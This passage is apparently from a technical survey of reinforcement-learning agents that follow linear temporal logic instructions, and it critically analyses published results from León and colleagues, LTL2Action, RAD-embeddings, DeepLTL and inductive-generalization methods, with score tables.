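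The Atari network was good at finding objects, but its instructions made no difference. Its scores were nearly the same even with positive instructions (3.89 and 3.92), so negation was not the reason. It had not learned to use a picture of an unfamiliar object. The grid network did follow its instructions, but its reliable score was lower than the Atari network's, perhaps because it was slower. On longer formulas, the grid network trained on six objects took about 49 steps per instruction, and the Atari network took about 26.

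Researchers have since found the same problem in robot models that follow English commands. *LangForce* (2026) compares two versions of one such model on 24 tabletop tasks. The version with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the version that never received one succeeded 44.6%, because the scene was usually enough to identify the task. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers replaced the goal in the instruction, and in nearly every case the robot still carried out the original task.

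### How the vision network fits the grid

The layers that process images are convolutional: they slide a small window across the image and apply the same calculation at each position. A Minecraft tile is 9 pixels wide. The grid network's first window is 3 pixels wide and moves 3 pixels at a time, so three positions span a tile exactly. Its second layer combines the results into one output cell per tile. Iron therefore gets the same code anywhere on the map and in the instruction row. The Atari network's first window is 8 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time, so it straddles tile borders and covers a different part of each tile. As a result, the same object can get different codes in different places.

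León and colleagues call a network weakly aligned if its window sizes and steps divide the tile size, and strongly aligned if it also produces one output cell per tile. MiniGrid tiles are 8 pixels wide, so the Atari network is weakly aligned there. León and colleagues class ResNet, the type of vision network Hill's group used, the opposite way, as weakly aligned in Minecraft and unaligned in MiniGrid. The table gives scores for negated instructions about test objects, listing those for reliable instructions before those for deceptive ones.

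| World and vision network | Alignment | 6 training objects | 20 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, Atari | none | 3.82 / 3.81 | 3.94 / 3.97 |
| Minecraft, ResNet | weak | 3.52 / 3.49 | 3.09 / 1.26 |
| Minecraft, grid network | strong | 2.20 / 0.44 | 4.40 / 0.14 |
| Minecraft, grid network, frozen | strong | 2.23 / 1.04 | 2.25 / 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, Atari | weak | 2.83 / 0.44 | 2.77 / 0.34 |
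| MiniGrid, ResNet | none | 3.02 / 2.97 | 5.05 / 0.20 |
| MiniGrid, grid network | strong | 2.01 / 0.41 | 5.03 / 0.16 |
| MiniGrid, grid network, frozen | strong | 1.61 / 0.75 | 2.16 / 0.98 |

The agent with the Atari network ignores its instructions in Minecraft but follows them in MiniGrid, so the network alone doesn't explain the failure. A plausible reason for the difference is that the network is aligned with MiniGrid's tiles, but MiniGrid also gives instructions as text and lets the agent learn the test objects' names, which could help as well. Alignment seems to matter most when examples are scarce, since with 20 objects the unaligned ResNet did as well in MiniGrid as the grid network.

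In the frozen variant, the convolutional layers keep their random weights and only the later layers learn. It still scored about twice as high with reliable instructions as with deceptive ones. León and colleagues conclude that choosing the right convolutional layers can matter more than training them. That fits the comparison with the Atari network in Minecraft. But with deceptive instructions, the frozen variant scored about the same as a random walker, while the fully trained grid network scored far lower when it had 20 training objects. Training the layers therefore made the agent follow instructions more consistently.

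The results with six objects vary a lot between runs. In Minecraft, the grid network scores 2.20 on negated instructions, with a standard deviation of 1.30 over five runs, and 3.25 on positive instructions, with a standard deviation of 1.89. With 20 objects, its mean score on negated instructions is 4.40 and the standard deviation falls to 0.66. The experiments are better evidence that an agent can learn negation from six examples than that it usually does.

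Designing the grid network also requires knowing the tile size in advance, and a camera image of a real room has no tiles. León and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that methods for automatically designing networks could find a suitable architecture.

### Disjunctions and longer formulas

The agents had more trouble with disjunction. León and colleagues tested "get A or B" on maps that contained only A, only B, or both, along with objects that carried a penalty. In MiniGrid, when only the first-named object was present, ResNet with 20 training objects scored 6.14 with reliable instructions and 1.49 with deceptive ones. When only the second was present, it scored 2.60 and 2.37. It had apparently learned to look for the first object and mostly ignore the second, although the researchers had included training maps with only one of the two objects to prevent this. The grid network followed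 the instruction in both cases, scoring 2.61 and 0.39 for the first object and 1.81 and 0.50 for the second.

In Minecraft, with both objects present, the grid network scored 2.23 and 0.57 after training on six objects, and 3.53 and 0.44 after training on 20. The standard deviation of both reliable scores is 4.79, larger than either score. The published table repeats most of the standard deviations in these two rows exactly, so some of them may be copying errors. Either way, we cannot use them to judge how consistent the agents were.

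The researchers also tried five longer formulas on 200 maps, using only the six test objects. The simplest required getting wood and iron in any order and then using the workbench. The most demanding took four or five visits, and three of the five contained a negated task.

| Vision network (Minecraft) | 6 training objects: reward, steps | 20 training objects: reward, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 2.45, 26 | 2.99, 21 |
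| ResNet | 2.68, 49 | 3.49, 27 |
| Grid network | 3.08, 49 | 7.45, 33 |
| Grid network, frozen | 2.74, 57 | 5.49, 38 |

With six training objects, the differences in reward were small compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was 1.49 for the grid network. With 20 training objects, the grid network earned more than twice as much reward as the Atari network. The Atari network took the fewest steps in both cases, as one would expect of an agent that heads for whatever is nearest. A random walker needs about 110 steps.

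The network still receives one subtask at a time, so the test shows that it can still handle new objects over several subtasks in a row, but not that it can interpret a longer formula.

### Why León's agents needed fewer examples

ResNet learned to negate unfamiliar objects from 20 examples in León's experiments, but reached only 60% accuracy with 40 examples in Hill's. León and colleagues attribute the difference to their validation set. They argue that an agent first learns a general meaning for negation, but loses it if training goes on too long. The agent then treats *copper∼* as a single word for the list of training objects other than copper, as Hill and colleagues suspected.

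To check this, León and colleagues trained ResNet on 20 Minecraft objects until its performance stopped improving, then compared its final weights with those that had done best on the validation objects.

| Instructions about test objects | Final weights: reliable / deceptive | Weights chosen by validation: reliable / deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.08 / 1.34 | 3.30 / 1.10 |
| Negated | 1.18 / 1.61 | 3.09 / 1.26 |

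Longer training barely changed how the agent handled positive instructions. With negated instructions, however, the agent ended up scoring higher when the instruction was deceptive, so it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. This matches the below-chance result in Hill's room. A test of positive instructions alone would have missed the harm done by longer training.

The explanation is convincing for this network in this world, but it may not account for the whole gap. Hill's agent worked in a 3D room with realistic objects and different controls, and León's group did not repeat the experiment there. Early stopping also requires more than the six training examples. The agent never trains on the six validation objects, but the researchers use its performance on them to decide which weights to keep, so in Minecraft the method needs twelve objects with known correct answers.

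### From "something other than wood" to "avoid wood"

Hill and León both used "not wood" to mean "get something other than wood". In LTL, *wood∼* means that the agent eventually reaches some other object at a moment when it is not at wood. An avoid clause is stricter, because it applies to every step up to some point. If the agent touches wood and then iron, its path satisfies *wood∼* but violates ¬wood U iron, because the agent touched wood before iron. Task Temporal Logic cannot express the second formula. In training, the agent loses a point for touching wood even when the task is *wood∼*, so it has a reason to avoid wood, although the formula does not require this.

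León, Shanahan and Belardinelli tested avoid clauses in a later paper, *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (2021). They added "until" to their language, so that tasks could take the form "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". They also changed the agent's network. Usually, most layers have access to both the instruction and the observation. In the new design, one channel describes the surroundings without access to the instruction. Another combines the instruction with the observation and compresses the result into 16 numbers, which the researchers call a latent goal. The final layers choose actions from the outputs of both channels.

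"Go to the red square" and "go to the green square" require the same movements if the target square is in the same place. A network that represents both as "go to the bottom right" should depend less on which objects it saw in training.

The agents trained on small maps, 7 to 10 tiles wide, with at least 200,000 different tasks. The Minecraft tests used 20 objects that were absent from training. In MiniGrid, an agent might have to avoid orange lava after seeing "orange" and "lava" only in instructions to reach something. The researchers tried four types of network module, each in the ordinary design and in the latent-goal design, and scaled scores so that 100 was the best run for that world and map size. On the largest maps, 22 tiles wide, the best latent-goal agent scored 65 on unseen Minecraft instructions, and the best ordinary agent scored 49. In MiniGrid the scores were 30 and 24. But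 on 7-tile Minecraft maps, an ordinary agent came first, with 37 against 32.

Agents generalized better when the latent goal was more compressed. On 14-tile maps, latent goals of 4 and 256 numbers gave similar scores on training instructions (72 and 71), but the scores on unseen instructions were 60 and 33. As in León's earlier experiments, training performance was a poor predictor of generalization.

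The researchers then tested whether the avoid clause affected the agents' behavior. The real task and its reward were always based on "avoid *c* until you reach *p*", with both objects new to the agent. The agent received either the full instruction, only "reach *p*", or the deceptive instruction "stay on *c* until you reach *p*". A random walker scores 12.5.

| Network module | Full instruction | Avoid clause removed | Deceptive instruction |
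|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, latent goal | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Relation network | 14.0 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Relation network, latent goal | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention, latent goal | 43.8 | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| PrediNet | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet, latent goal | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

PrediNet is a module for representing relations between objects. The middle column shows how well an agent does when it knows where to go but not what to avoid. Five of the eight agents scored at least twice as high when they also received the avoid clause, so they could apply it to objects they had never seen. The other three gained almost nothing from it or did slightly worse. This difference would not have been visible from overall reward. On the largest Minecraft maps, the ordinary PrediNet and fully connected agents both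 scored 38 on unseen instructions, but only the fully connected agent used the avoid clause.

León and colleagues believe that this was the first evidence of an agent applying negation in its ordinary logical sense to new instructions. The tasks were simple, with one avoid clause and one object to reach. The agent lost a point each time it touched the forbidden object, but the episode continued, and the researchers still counted the task as complete if the agent later reached its goal. The scores therefore show that many agents tried to avoid the object, but not how often they succeeded. That success rate matters more in continuous control, where agents often break avoid clauses.

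## Deeper sequences and more parallel parts: LTL2Action

León's agents dealt with one avoid clause and one target at a time. Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced the LTL2Action agent in 2021. They tested it on formulas with six avoid clauses and sequences of up to fifteen visits, after training it on shallower formulas with fewer conjuncts. It handled deeper sequences almost perfectly, but when the researchers added a third conjunct to tasks with avoid clauses, its average reward fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

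### Reading what is left of the formula

At every step, a program progresses the formula and simplifies the result. A graph network encodes the syntax tree of the remaining formula as 32 numbers, and another network encodes the observation. The policy uses both encodings to choose an action.

Unlike Kuo's agent, the LTL2Action agent doesn't need a memory, because it uses progression. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy using only the current state and the progressed formula earns as much expected reward as the best policy that remembers the whole episode.

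In the graph network, each node of the tree starts with numbers that encode its symbol. In each round, every node combines its own numbers with those of its children. The network has separate weights for left and right children, so it can distinguish a U b from b U a. After eight rounds, the numbers at the root represent the formula.

Symbols more than eight branches below the root therefore cannot influence it. In ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ …))), each further step lies two branches lower, so only the letters of the first four steps reach the root. Jackermeier and colleagues advise choosing enough rounds to cover the deepest formulas in the task distribution. The tests of LTL2Action included formulas deeper than its eight rounds could cover, which affects how their results should be interpreted.

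### The locked door

Vaezipoor and colleagues use a small grid world to show why an agent should read the whole remaining formula. The grid has two rooms, one with a blue and a red square and the other with a blue and a green square. Each door locks behind the agent, so it can visit only one room. The task is either F (blue ∧ F red) or F (blue ∧ F green), with equal probability.

A myopic agent receives "reach blue" in both cases. It can reach blue in either room, so it has no reason to prefer the right one and succeeds half the time. An agent that reads the whole formula knows which colour comes after blue and can learn to succeed every time.

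For their main experiments, Vaezipoor and colleagues also built a myopic agent based on León's work and similar methods. For each letter, a program gives the agent a label showing whether reaching that letter now would advance the task, change nothing, or make the task impossible. The agent never receives the formula. It did not generalize better to unseen formulas than agents given the formula's syntax tree, although the researchers considered it reasonable to expect that it would, since the labels are much easier to learn from.

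### Two families of tasks

The first family, partially ordered tasks, consists of sequences that the agent can work on in parallel, such as

F ((a ∨ b) ∧ F c) ∧ F (c ∧ F d).

For example, a task may require the agent to visit either a or b, then later c, and also to visit c, then later d. The route a, c, d satisfies both parts because a single visit to c counts toward both. These tasks have no avoid clauses, so the agent can fail only by running out of time. The sampler can produce over 5 × 10³⁹ such tasks.

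Avoidance tasks also have parallel sequences, but every step forbids a letter:

(¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j))) ∧ (¬g U (l ∧ (¬f U i))).

At the start, the agent must avoid both a and g. When it reaches k, it no longer has to avoid a, but it must now avoid h. The sampler never repeats a letter within a formula, so a letter that one part forbids is never a target in another part.

The researchers tested depth and the number of conjuncts separately:

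| Task family | Training | Deeper test | Test with more conjuncts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 1–2 conjuncts, depth 1–3 | 1 conjunct, depth 6 | 3 conjuncts, depth 2 |
| Partially ordered | 1–4 conjuncts, depth 1–5 | 2–4 conjuncts, depth 15 | 12 conjuncts, depth 3–5 |

Some agents were first pretrained to read formulas without an environment. At each step, the agent picks one letter to make true, trying to satisfy a formula from the same sampler as quickly as possible. This resembles Kuo's Symbol domain, except that a program progresses the formula. The researchers then moved the trained formula encoder into the LetterWorld agent, which sped up its learning. Because the sampler is the same, pretraining does not expose the agent to deeper formulas or more conjuncts.

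### Results on larger formulas

The table shows the average total reward in LetterWorld, with +1 for satisfying the formula and −1 for violating it. Each number covers 30 training runs with 100 episodes each. The recurrent network is a GRU, which reads the formula as a string of symbols instead of a tree.

| Agent | Avoidance: training sampler | Avoidance: deeper | Avoidance: more conjuncts | Partially ordered: training sampler | Partially ordered: deeper | Partially ordered: more conjuncts |
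|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Graph network, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network, no progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

For partially ordered tasks, the reward equals the success rate. For avoidance tasks, it equals the success rate minus the violation rate, so a reward of 0.57 means that the agent succeeded in between 57% and 78.5% of episodes. The success rate is 57% if all the other episodes timed out, and 78.5% if they all ended in a violation.

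By the same calculation, the agent without progression, which had a reward of −0.35, violated at least 35% of the formulas with three conjuncts and satisfied at most 32.5%. Training may have made it unnecessarily hard for this agent to remember its progress, because the learning signal reached back only four steps. However, Vaezipoor and colleagues report that extending this range did not help.

Much of the myopic agent's disadvantage does not show up in its success rate. On partially ordered tasks with twelve conjuncts, it succeeded as often as the others but earned a lower discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.94 per step, the published figures correspond to roughly 61 steps per success for the myopic agent and 54 for the graph network. For sequences of depth 15, the figures are about 87 and 79. Both exceed the usual limit of 75 steps, so the researchers must have allowed more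 time in that test. The difference is modest because LetterWorld has no locked doors, and a poor choice of route usually adds only a few moves.

The graph network's high scores on deeper formulas also depend on the test set, since LTL2Action succeeded in only 42% of its attempts at the finite LetterWorld tasks that Jackermeier and colleagues used in 2026.

### What the depth tests measure

The conference poster by Vaezipoor and colleagues says that agents generalize to instructions up to three times larger than those in training. This holds for partially ordered tasks, where the depth rose from 5 to 15 and the number of conjuncts from 4 to 12. But the avoidance formulas did not get larger overall. The largest training formula has two sequences of three steps, the deeper test has one sequence of six, and the test with more conjuncts has three sequences of two. All three use twelve letters,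 require six visits, contain six avoid clauses and are 29 symbols long.

Both avoidance tests require six visits, so the agent has the same number of chances to make a navigation error in each, but the graph network scored 0.98 on one and 0.57 on the other. The recurrent network's score fell from 0.89 on training-sized tasks to 0.42 on the deeper ones. It had trained on strings just as long, so the deeper nesting must have caused it more difficulty than the length.

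Accumulated errors may explain most of the myopic agent's drop from 0.88 to 0.71. Training formulas require about three visits on average, if the sampler chooses each size equally often. An agent that scores 0.88 over three visits should score about 0.77 over six.

For partially ordered tasks, the agent's success rate of 0.97 on the depth test shows that it can keep working through a long task, but not that it can interpret a deeper formula. In a sequence of fifteen visits, the fifth "eventually" lies at least eight branches below the root, so information from anything nested inside it can't reach the root in eight rounds. The graph network therefore produces exactly the same 32 numbers for the whole sequence as for its first five steps, and sequences of five steps occur in training. As the agent completes visits, progression brings later letters within reach, but the network never has to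 represent a sequence deeper than those it trained on.

The recurrent network reads the entire string, including letters that won't matter for many steps, and it succeeded on only 29% of these tasks. Vaezipoor and colleagues attribute the graph network's advantage to its architecture, which matches the tree structure of the formula. That may well be part of the reason, but the eight-round limit also keeps distant parts of the formula from influencing the policy, which could matter just as much. Training the graph network with enough rounds to read all fifteen steps would help separate the two explanations.

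The deeper avoidance test is better evidence that the graph network generalizes. Training sequences have at most three steps, but at the start of this test the root receives letters from four, so its input is unfamiliar for the first half of the task. With a reward of 0.98, the agent must have succeeded in at least 98% of episodes. The evidence is still limited, because each new step has the same form as the others and only one letter is off limits at a time.

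### Why a third conjunct hurts only avoidance tasks

Vaezipoor and colleagues explain the drop to 0.57 by noting that the agent had seen at most two conjuncts in training. This is probably part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because in partially ordered tasks the success rate barely changed when the number of conjuncts tripled from 4 to 12.

In a partially ordered task, an agent that overlooks part of the formula can still work on the parts it has understood. Progression removes those parts once they are done, which makes the remaining formula easier to read. The graph network probably benefits from this in the test with twelve conjuncts. If the syntax tree nests the conjuncts as the sampler does, letters from only about half of them reach the root at the start, but the agent can leave the others until later. In an avoidance task, by contrast, an overlooked clause can end the episode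 at the next step.

The eight-round limit doesn't explain the failure on avoidance tasks, because with three conjuncts of depth two, every letter is at most six branches below the root. The agent also probably didn't run out of time, since it needed only about 18 steps to make six visits in a fixed order. Unless the unfamiliar formulas made it wander or get stuck, most of its failures were probably violations, which would put its success rate closer to 78.5% than to 57%.

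The myopic agent also fell to 0.58, even though it receives a list of useful and forbidden letters and so cannot misread the formula. It had never had to avoid three letters at once, which together occupy six of the 49 squares. The recurrent network scored 0.58 too. Three agents with such different inputs would be unlikely to score almost the same if the main problem were misreading the syntax tree. A simpler explanation for the drop is that none of them had learned to steer around three forbidden letters while choosing among three targets.

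Some of the drop in performance may still come from how the network encodes the formula. Pretraining affects only the formula encoder, and it raised the graph network's reward from 0.57 to 0.64. The published table gives no error margins, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain is due to chance. Testing on tasks with three sequences, only two of which have avoid clauses, would help show whether the problem is the third prohibition, in which case performance would recover, or the third sequence.

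The unfamiliar situation also doesn't last long. The agent finishes one of its three sequences after two to four of the six visits, which leaves two, as in training. Most of the additional failures therefore probably occur early in the task, while three avoid clauses still apply.

LTL2Action did not repeat these tests in ZoneEnv. It trained the agent there on single sequences of one or two steps, because the agent rarely earned any reward on longer ones, and tested it on the same kind of task. The graph network solved almost all of these tasks, while the myopic agent often ran out of time. These results show that the method works with continuous controls, but not that it also generalizes to deeper formulas in that setting.

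### Letters that did not occur in training

LTL2Action normally gives each letter its own input channel, so it has no way to represent a new one. In a small additional experiment, Vaezipoor and colleagues instead assigned each letter a list of three random numbers, which appeared both on the map and in the formula. The agent could then look for a match without having seen the letter before, much as León's agents matched a picture in the instruction to one on the map.

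The researchers trained this agent on avoidance tasks of depth two with twelve letters. Its average return was 0.67 when half the test letters were new and 0.61 when all of them were, compared with −0.37 for an agent acting at random. The new agent had thus learned, to some extent, to match letters in general. However, the comparison does not include its score on the original twelve letters. Some of its failures may be unrelated to novelty, since random lists of only three numbers can be similar enough for the agent to confuse two letters.

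### Larger tasks as later members of a series

Another approach starts from tasks that form a regular series. In *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot arm that moves a tower of eight blocks, one at a time, to another place. Each move has the same formula: take the block to the target, then return for the next one. Only the positions change, because the source tower gets lower and the new one higher.

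Here the formula keeps its structure while the meaning of its propositions changes, which is the reverse of LTL2Action. The method also generates a separate policy network for each task in the series, instead of using a single policy that receives the formula as input.

The researchers assume that if the tasks change in a regular way, the weights of the networks may do so too. In their experiments, they calculate each weight w of the next network from the same weight of the current one:

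wᵢ₊₁ = κ₁wᵢ + κ₀.

Every weight has its own κ₁ and κ₀. Starting from a trained network for task 0, a program applies the rule once to get the network for task 1, and seven times to get the one for task 7. To learn the coefficients, the method changes them at random, generates the networks for all training tasks, and adjusts the coefficients in the directions that raise the reward. The training tasks with the lowest reward count most.

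A smooth rule fails if neighbouring tasks need very different behaviour. In one navigation example, the starting point moves to the right from task to task, until the better route goes around the other side of an obstacle. The method therefore divides the specification into stages, learns a separate rule for each, and trains a decision tree to choose the route. In the navigation example, the tree learned to send tasks up to number 4 through one region and later tasks through another.

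After training on the top four blocks of the tower, the arm could also move the bottom four. In another experiment, the agent had to visit five intermediate points whose positions shifted from task to task. It trained on six tasks and then solved five unseen ones, with a task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in over 90% of attempts. Subramanian and colleagues call this a generalization rate of 83%, which is the number of unseen tasks solved divided by the number of training tasks, not the share of unseen tasks solved. They also trained separately for each number of points, so these results do not show that an agent trained on three visits could make five.

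The method became unstable with more training tasks because rewards from different tasks pulled the coefficients in conflicting directions. In *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026) addressed this by first training a separate policy for each task, then fitting the coefficients so that the generated networks imitate those policies. This raised the share of unseen tasks solved to 6.19 times that of the earlier method.

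This works only if the separate policies have similar weights, but two networks can solve the same task with very different weights. The researchers therefore penalized each policy for moving far from the weights of the previous one. In drone navigation, the best run solved 26 unseen tasks with this penalty and only 3 without it. In these experiments, training always included the first and last tasks of the series, so every unseen task lay between two familiar ones. The bottom four blocks of the 2025 tower were a harder test in this respect, because they lay beyond the tasks used in training.

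## Random automata, random sequences and curricula: RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL

LTL2Action lost much of its reward when an avoidance task had three conjuncts, one more than its sampler ever produced. One remedy is to change what the network trains on. Instead of sampled formulas, RAD-embeddings trains on random automata and DeepLTL trains on random reach-avoid sequences. A program can translate a new formula into either form. Each method's success then depends on whether the translated task resembles something from training, however unusual the formula looks.

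### Growing automata out of reach-avoid sequences

Infinitely many automata exist, and any procedure for drawing them at random will produce some often and other, very similar ones almost never. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for a structure that all automata share. Every path through an automaton gives a reach-avoid sequence, so an agent that cannot follow such sequences cannot follow automata in general.

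Their sampler starts from random sequences and then distorts them:

1. It draws the number of automata in the task, from one to five. The agent has to satisfy all of them.
2. For each automaton, it draws a length and lays out a chain of states from start to success, plus a failure state. The automaton has at most ten states.
3. At each state in the chain, it picks one random letter that moves the agent forward and one that leads to failure. Every other letter has no effect with probability 0.9, and otherwise becomes another letter to reach or to avoid. With twelve letters, this adds one extra letter per state on average.
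4. It mutates the automaton by picking a state, a letter and a destination at random, and redirecting that letter to that destination.
5. It makes success final again, merges any states that have become equivalent, and discards the mutation if the task has become trivial. It then repeats steps 4 and 5 for the chosen number of mutations.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues call the results reach-avoid derived (RAD) automata. A plain sequence has a single route to success, but a mutation can add a shortcut, a detour or a way out of the failure state. The agent then has to choose between routes, as it would with the automaton of a complicated formula. The researchers argue that such a sampler would be harder to design for LTL, because it is difficult to generate formulas that are both interesting and satisfiable. Kuo and colleagues had to filter their random formulas, which supports this argument.

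The argument for expecting these automata to cover other kinds of task is that training contains the parts of every automaton. That much is correct, but experiments are needed to show whether a network trained on those parts can handle a much larger arrangement of them.

The sampler also produces mostly small tasks. It draws the number of automata in each task from a geometric distribution with parameter 0.5, so about half of all tasks contain one automaton and only about 3% contain five.

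### Reading automata before learning to move

Yalcinkaya and colleagues keep the automata in a task separate instead of multiplying them into one. Five automata of ten states each have 50 states in total, but their product could have up to 100,000. A graph network processes all of them, with a node for each state and each transition. Information flows backwards from later states to the starting states, then to a single "AND" node, whose 32 numbers represent the task.

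The network first trains for 10 million steps without an environment, much as in LTL2Action's pretraining. At each step, a single linear layer turns the 32 numbers into a choice of letter, and every automaton in the task takes the transition for that letter. The researchers then attach the network to an agent in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv and usually freeze it, so that only the rest of the policy learns.

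Agents barely learned RAD tasks in LetterWorld without pretraining, but with a frozen pretrained network they satisfied over 95% of them, in about five moves on average. Such short episodes also show that most of the training tasks are small. A follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), again used frozen embeddings and proved that the problem is PAC-learnable, meaning that enough samples will probably yield a nearly optimal policy. Such guarantees normally apply to tasks from the training distribution, so they don't establish how well the policy handles other tasks.

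### Other classes and larger automata

The researchers tested the agents on four other classes of task. Reach tasks are sequences of visits, and reach-avoid tasks add letters to avoid. In tasks "with redemption", the agent can recover from producing a forbidden letter by producing a different one. In parity tasks, producing the forbidden letter again undoes the violation, so the agent has to produce it an even number of times, a condition LTL cannot express.

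The sampler starts from reach-avoid sequences and mutates them. A one-step task has three states and twelve letters, which allows 3 × 12 × 3 = 108 mutations, and one of these turns it into a parity task. The tests on these other classes therefore mostly change how often each structure occurs. Only the tests on larger tasks go beyond what the sampler can produce.

In the pretraining setting, which has no map, the network satisfied at least about 90% of tasks in every class and nearly 100% in most. It came close to 100% with ten automata at once, twice the training maximum, and with sequences of length ten. The sequence test was closer to the training conditions, since training sequences could have up to nine steps, although such long ones were very rare.

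In LetterWorld, performance dropped most on long reach-avoid tasks with several automata, though the agent still satisfied over 90% of tasks with sequences of up to ten letters. Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out that the success state of a long task is beyond the network's range. The network passes information for eight rounds, and each step of a sequence takes two, so at the start, information about the success state reaches the AND node only if the sequence has at most three steps. As with LTL2Action, the success state of a longer task comes within range only as the agent completes earlier steps.

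The comparison with LTL2Action gives some evidence that the broader training distribution helps. On avoidance tasks with up to two conjuncts and three steps, the RAD agent did better than a version of LTL2Action trained on exactly those tasks. On partially ordered tasks, both methods scored 100%. They generalized about equally well to harder versions of both task families. But they also used different graph networks, so the training tasks may not account for the whole difference.

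In ZoneEnv, the agent could still handle ten automata at once if each was short, but it did much worse on sequences of five or more steps. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suspect timeouts, because the task classes with low success rates also had long episodes. The agent may have interpreted these tasks correctly but run out of time to carry them out, since the same kind of network had interpreted longer sequences almost perfectly when there was no robot to steer.

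### DeepLTL's sequences and stages

DeepLTL trains the agent on random reach-avoid sequences instead of automata. A program draws a sequence at the start of each episode, and the agent has to complete its steps in order. The agent receives +1 for finishing the last step and −1 for touching anything in the current avoid set, which also ends the episode.

The policy processes the sequence in two stages. One network adds up learned embeddings of the assignments in each reach set and each avoid set, so their order within a set makes no difference. A recurrent network then processes the steps from last to first, so the current subgoal comes last and has the most direct influence on the result.

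Jackermeier and Abate train the agent with a curriculum, whose stages differ between environments:

| Environment | Stages |
|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 1. One step, with one letter to reach and one to avoid<br>2. One step, with up to two letters to reach and up to two to avoid<br>3. The same with two steps<br>4. Three steps, with up to two letters to reach and up to three to avoid in each |
| ZoneEnv | 1. Up to two steps with nothing to avoid<br>2. Up to two steps with avoid sets<br>3. Larger reach and avoid sets, plus tasks that require staying in a colour |
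| FlatWorld | 1. Up to two steps, with or without avoid sets<br>2. Up to two assignments in each reach and avoid set |

The coloured regions in FlatWorld overlap, so several propositions can be true at once. The agent leaves the first LetterWorld stage when it succeeds on 95% of tasks, and the first FlatWorld stage when it succeeds on 80%. Jackermeier and Abate give no threshold for ZoneEnv.

In a later implementation, Jackermeier and colleagues use such a threshold with many copies of the environment running in parallel. A program tracks the success rate over a window of recent episodes from the most advanced stage. When the rate passes the threshold, the program opens the next stage. Each copy still on an earlier stage then moves up only with a fixed probability after each round of training, so the mix of tasks shifts gradually.

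### From a new formula to a sequence

When the trained agent receives a formula, a program does the following:

1. It converts the formula to a Büchi automaton.
2. It searches for all paths from the current state to an accepting loop, which for a finite task is just the success state.
3. It converts each path to a reach-avoid sequence.
4. It uses the agent's value function, a learned estimate of future reward, to score every sequence from the agent's present position, and gives the policy the best one.
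5. When the automaton changes state, it selects again from the sequences that remain.

Consider one of Jackermeier and Abate's ZoneEnv tests:

F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow))

The agent has to visit green before blue, then visit blue and yellow in either order. There are two paths through the automaton, and the one that visits blue second gives

(reach green, avoid blue), (reach blue, avoid yellow), (reach yellow, avoid nothing).

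In the second step, yellow is in the avoid set only because it would lead to a different state from the one on this path. Visiting yellow early would do no harm, since the agent could go to blue afterwards. The method therefore keeps an assignment in the avoid set only if producing it would lower the estimated value by at least 0.4. Yellow should fall short of this threshold, which would leave the sequence (reach green, avoid blue), (reach blue), (reach yellow).

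In ZoneEnv, the sampler could not have produced this sequence, because apart from the staying tasks, no stage that Jackermeier and Abate describe has more than two steps. The policy's input is therefore new until the agent reaches green. After that, only (reach blue), (reach yellow) is left, and sequences like this occur in training from the first stage onwards.

In LetterWorld, the same formula with letters in place of colours would be within the sampler's range, since the last stage has three steps, but the agent probably would not have met that exact sequence. Each step can have up to two letters to reach and up to three others to avoid, which gives 14,400 options per step and about 3 × 10¹² three-step sequences, far more than the agent can practise in 15 million moves. In ZoneEnv, by contrast, if each step has one colour to reach and at most one to avoid, there are at most 256 two-step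 sequences, and training lasts for at least 15,000 episodes. Many "new" ZoneEnv formulas reduce to inputs that the agent has met repeatedly.

The size of a formula is a poor guide to whether its sequence is familiar:

| Formula | A sequence that satisfies it | Could the sampler produce it? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)) | (d, avoid f), (b) | Yes | 0.98 |
| The LetterWorld formula with 656 automaton states | (i), (l or f, avoid b, c, k), (g, avoid b, c, d) | Yes | 0.98 |
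| ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g) | (f, avoid a, b, c, d, e), (g) | No, too many letters to avoid | 0.82 |
| F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | (green, avoid blue), (blue), (yellow) | No, too many steps for ZoneEnv | 0.91 |

The formula with 656 states has complicated nested conditions, but there are many ways to satisfy it. One of them takes three steps, with at most two letters to reach and three to avoid, which is exactly the limit of the last training stage. The third formula is far simpler, but the only way to satisfy it requires avoiding five letters at once.

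The layout of the grid, rather than the unfamiliar input, may explain the lower score on the third formula. Five letters occupy ten of the 49 squares and may block the way in some layouts. Jackermeier and Abate attribute a formula's difficulty mainly to the environment.

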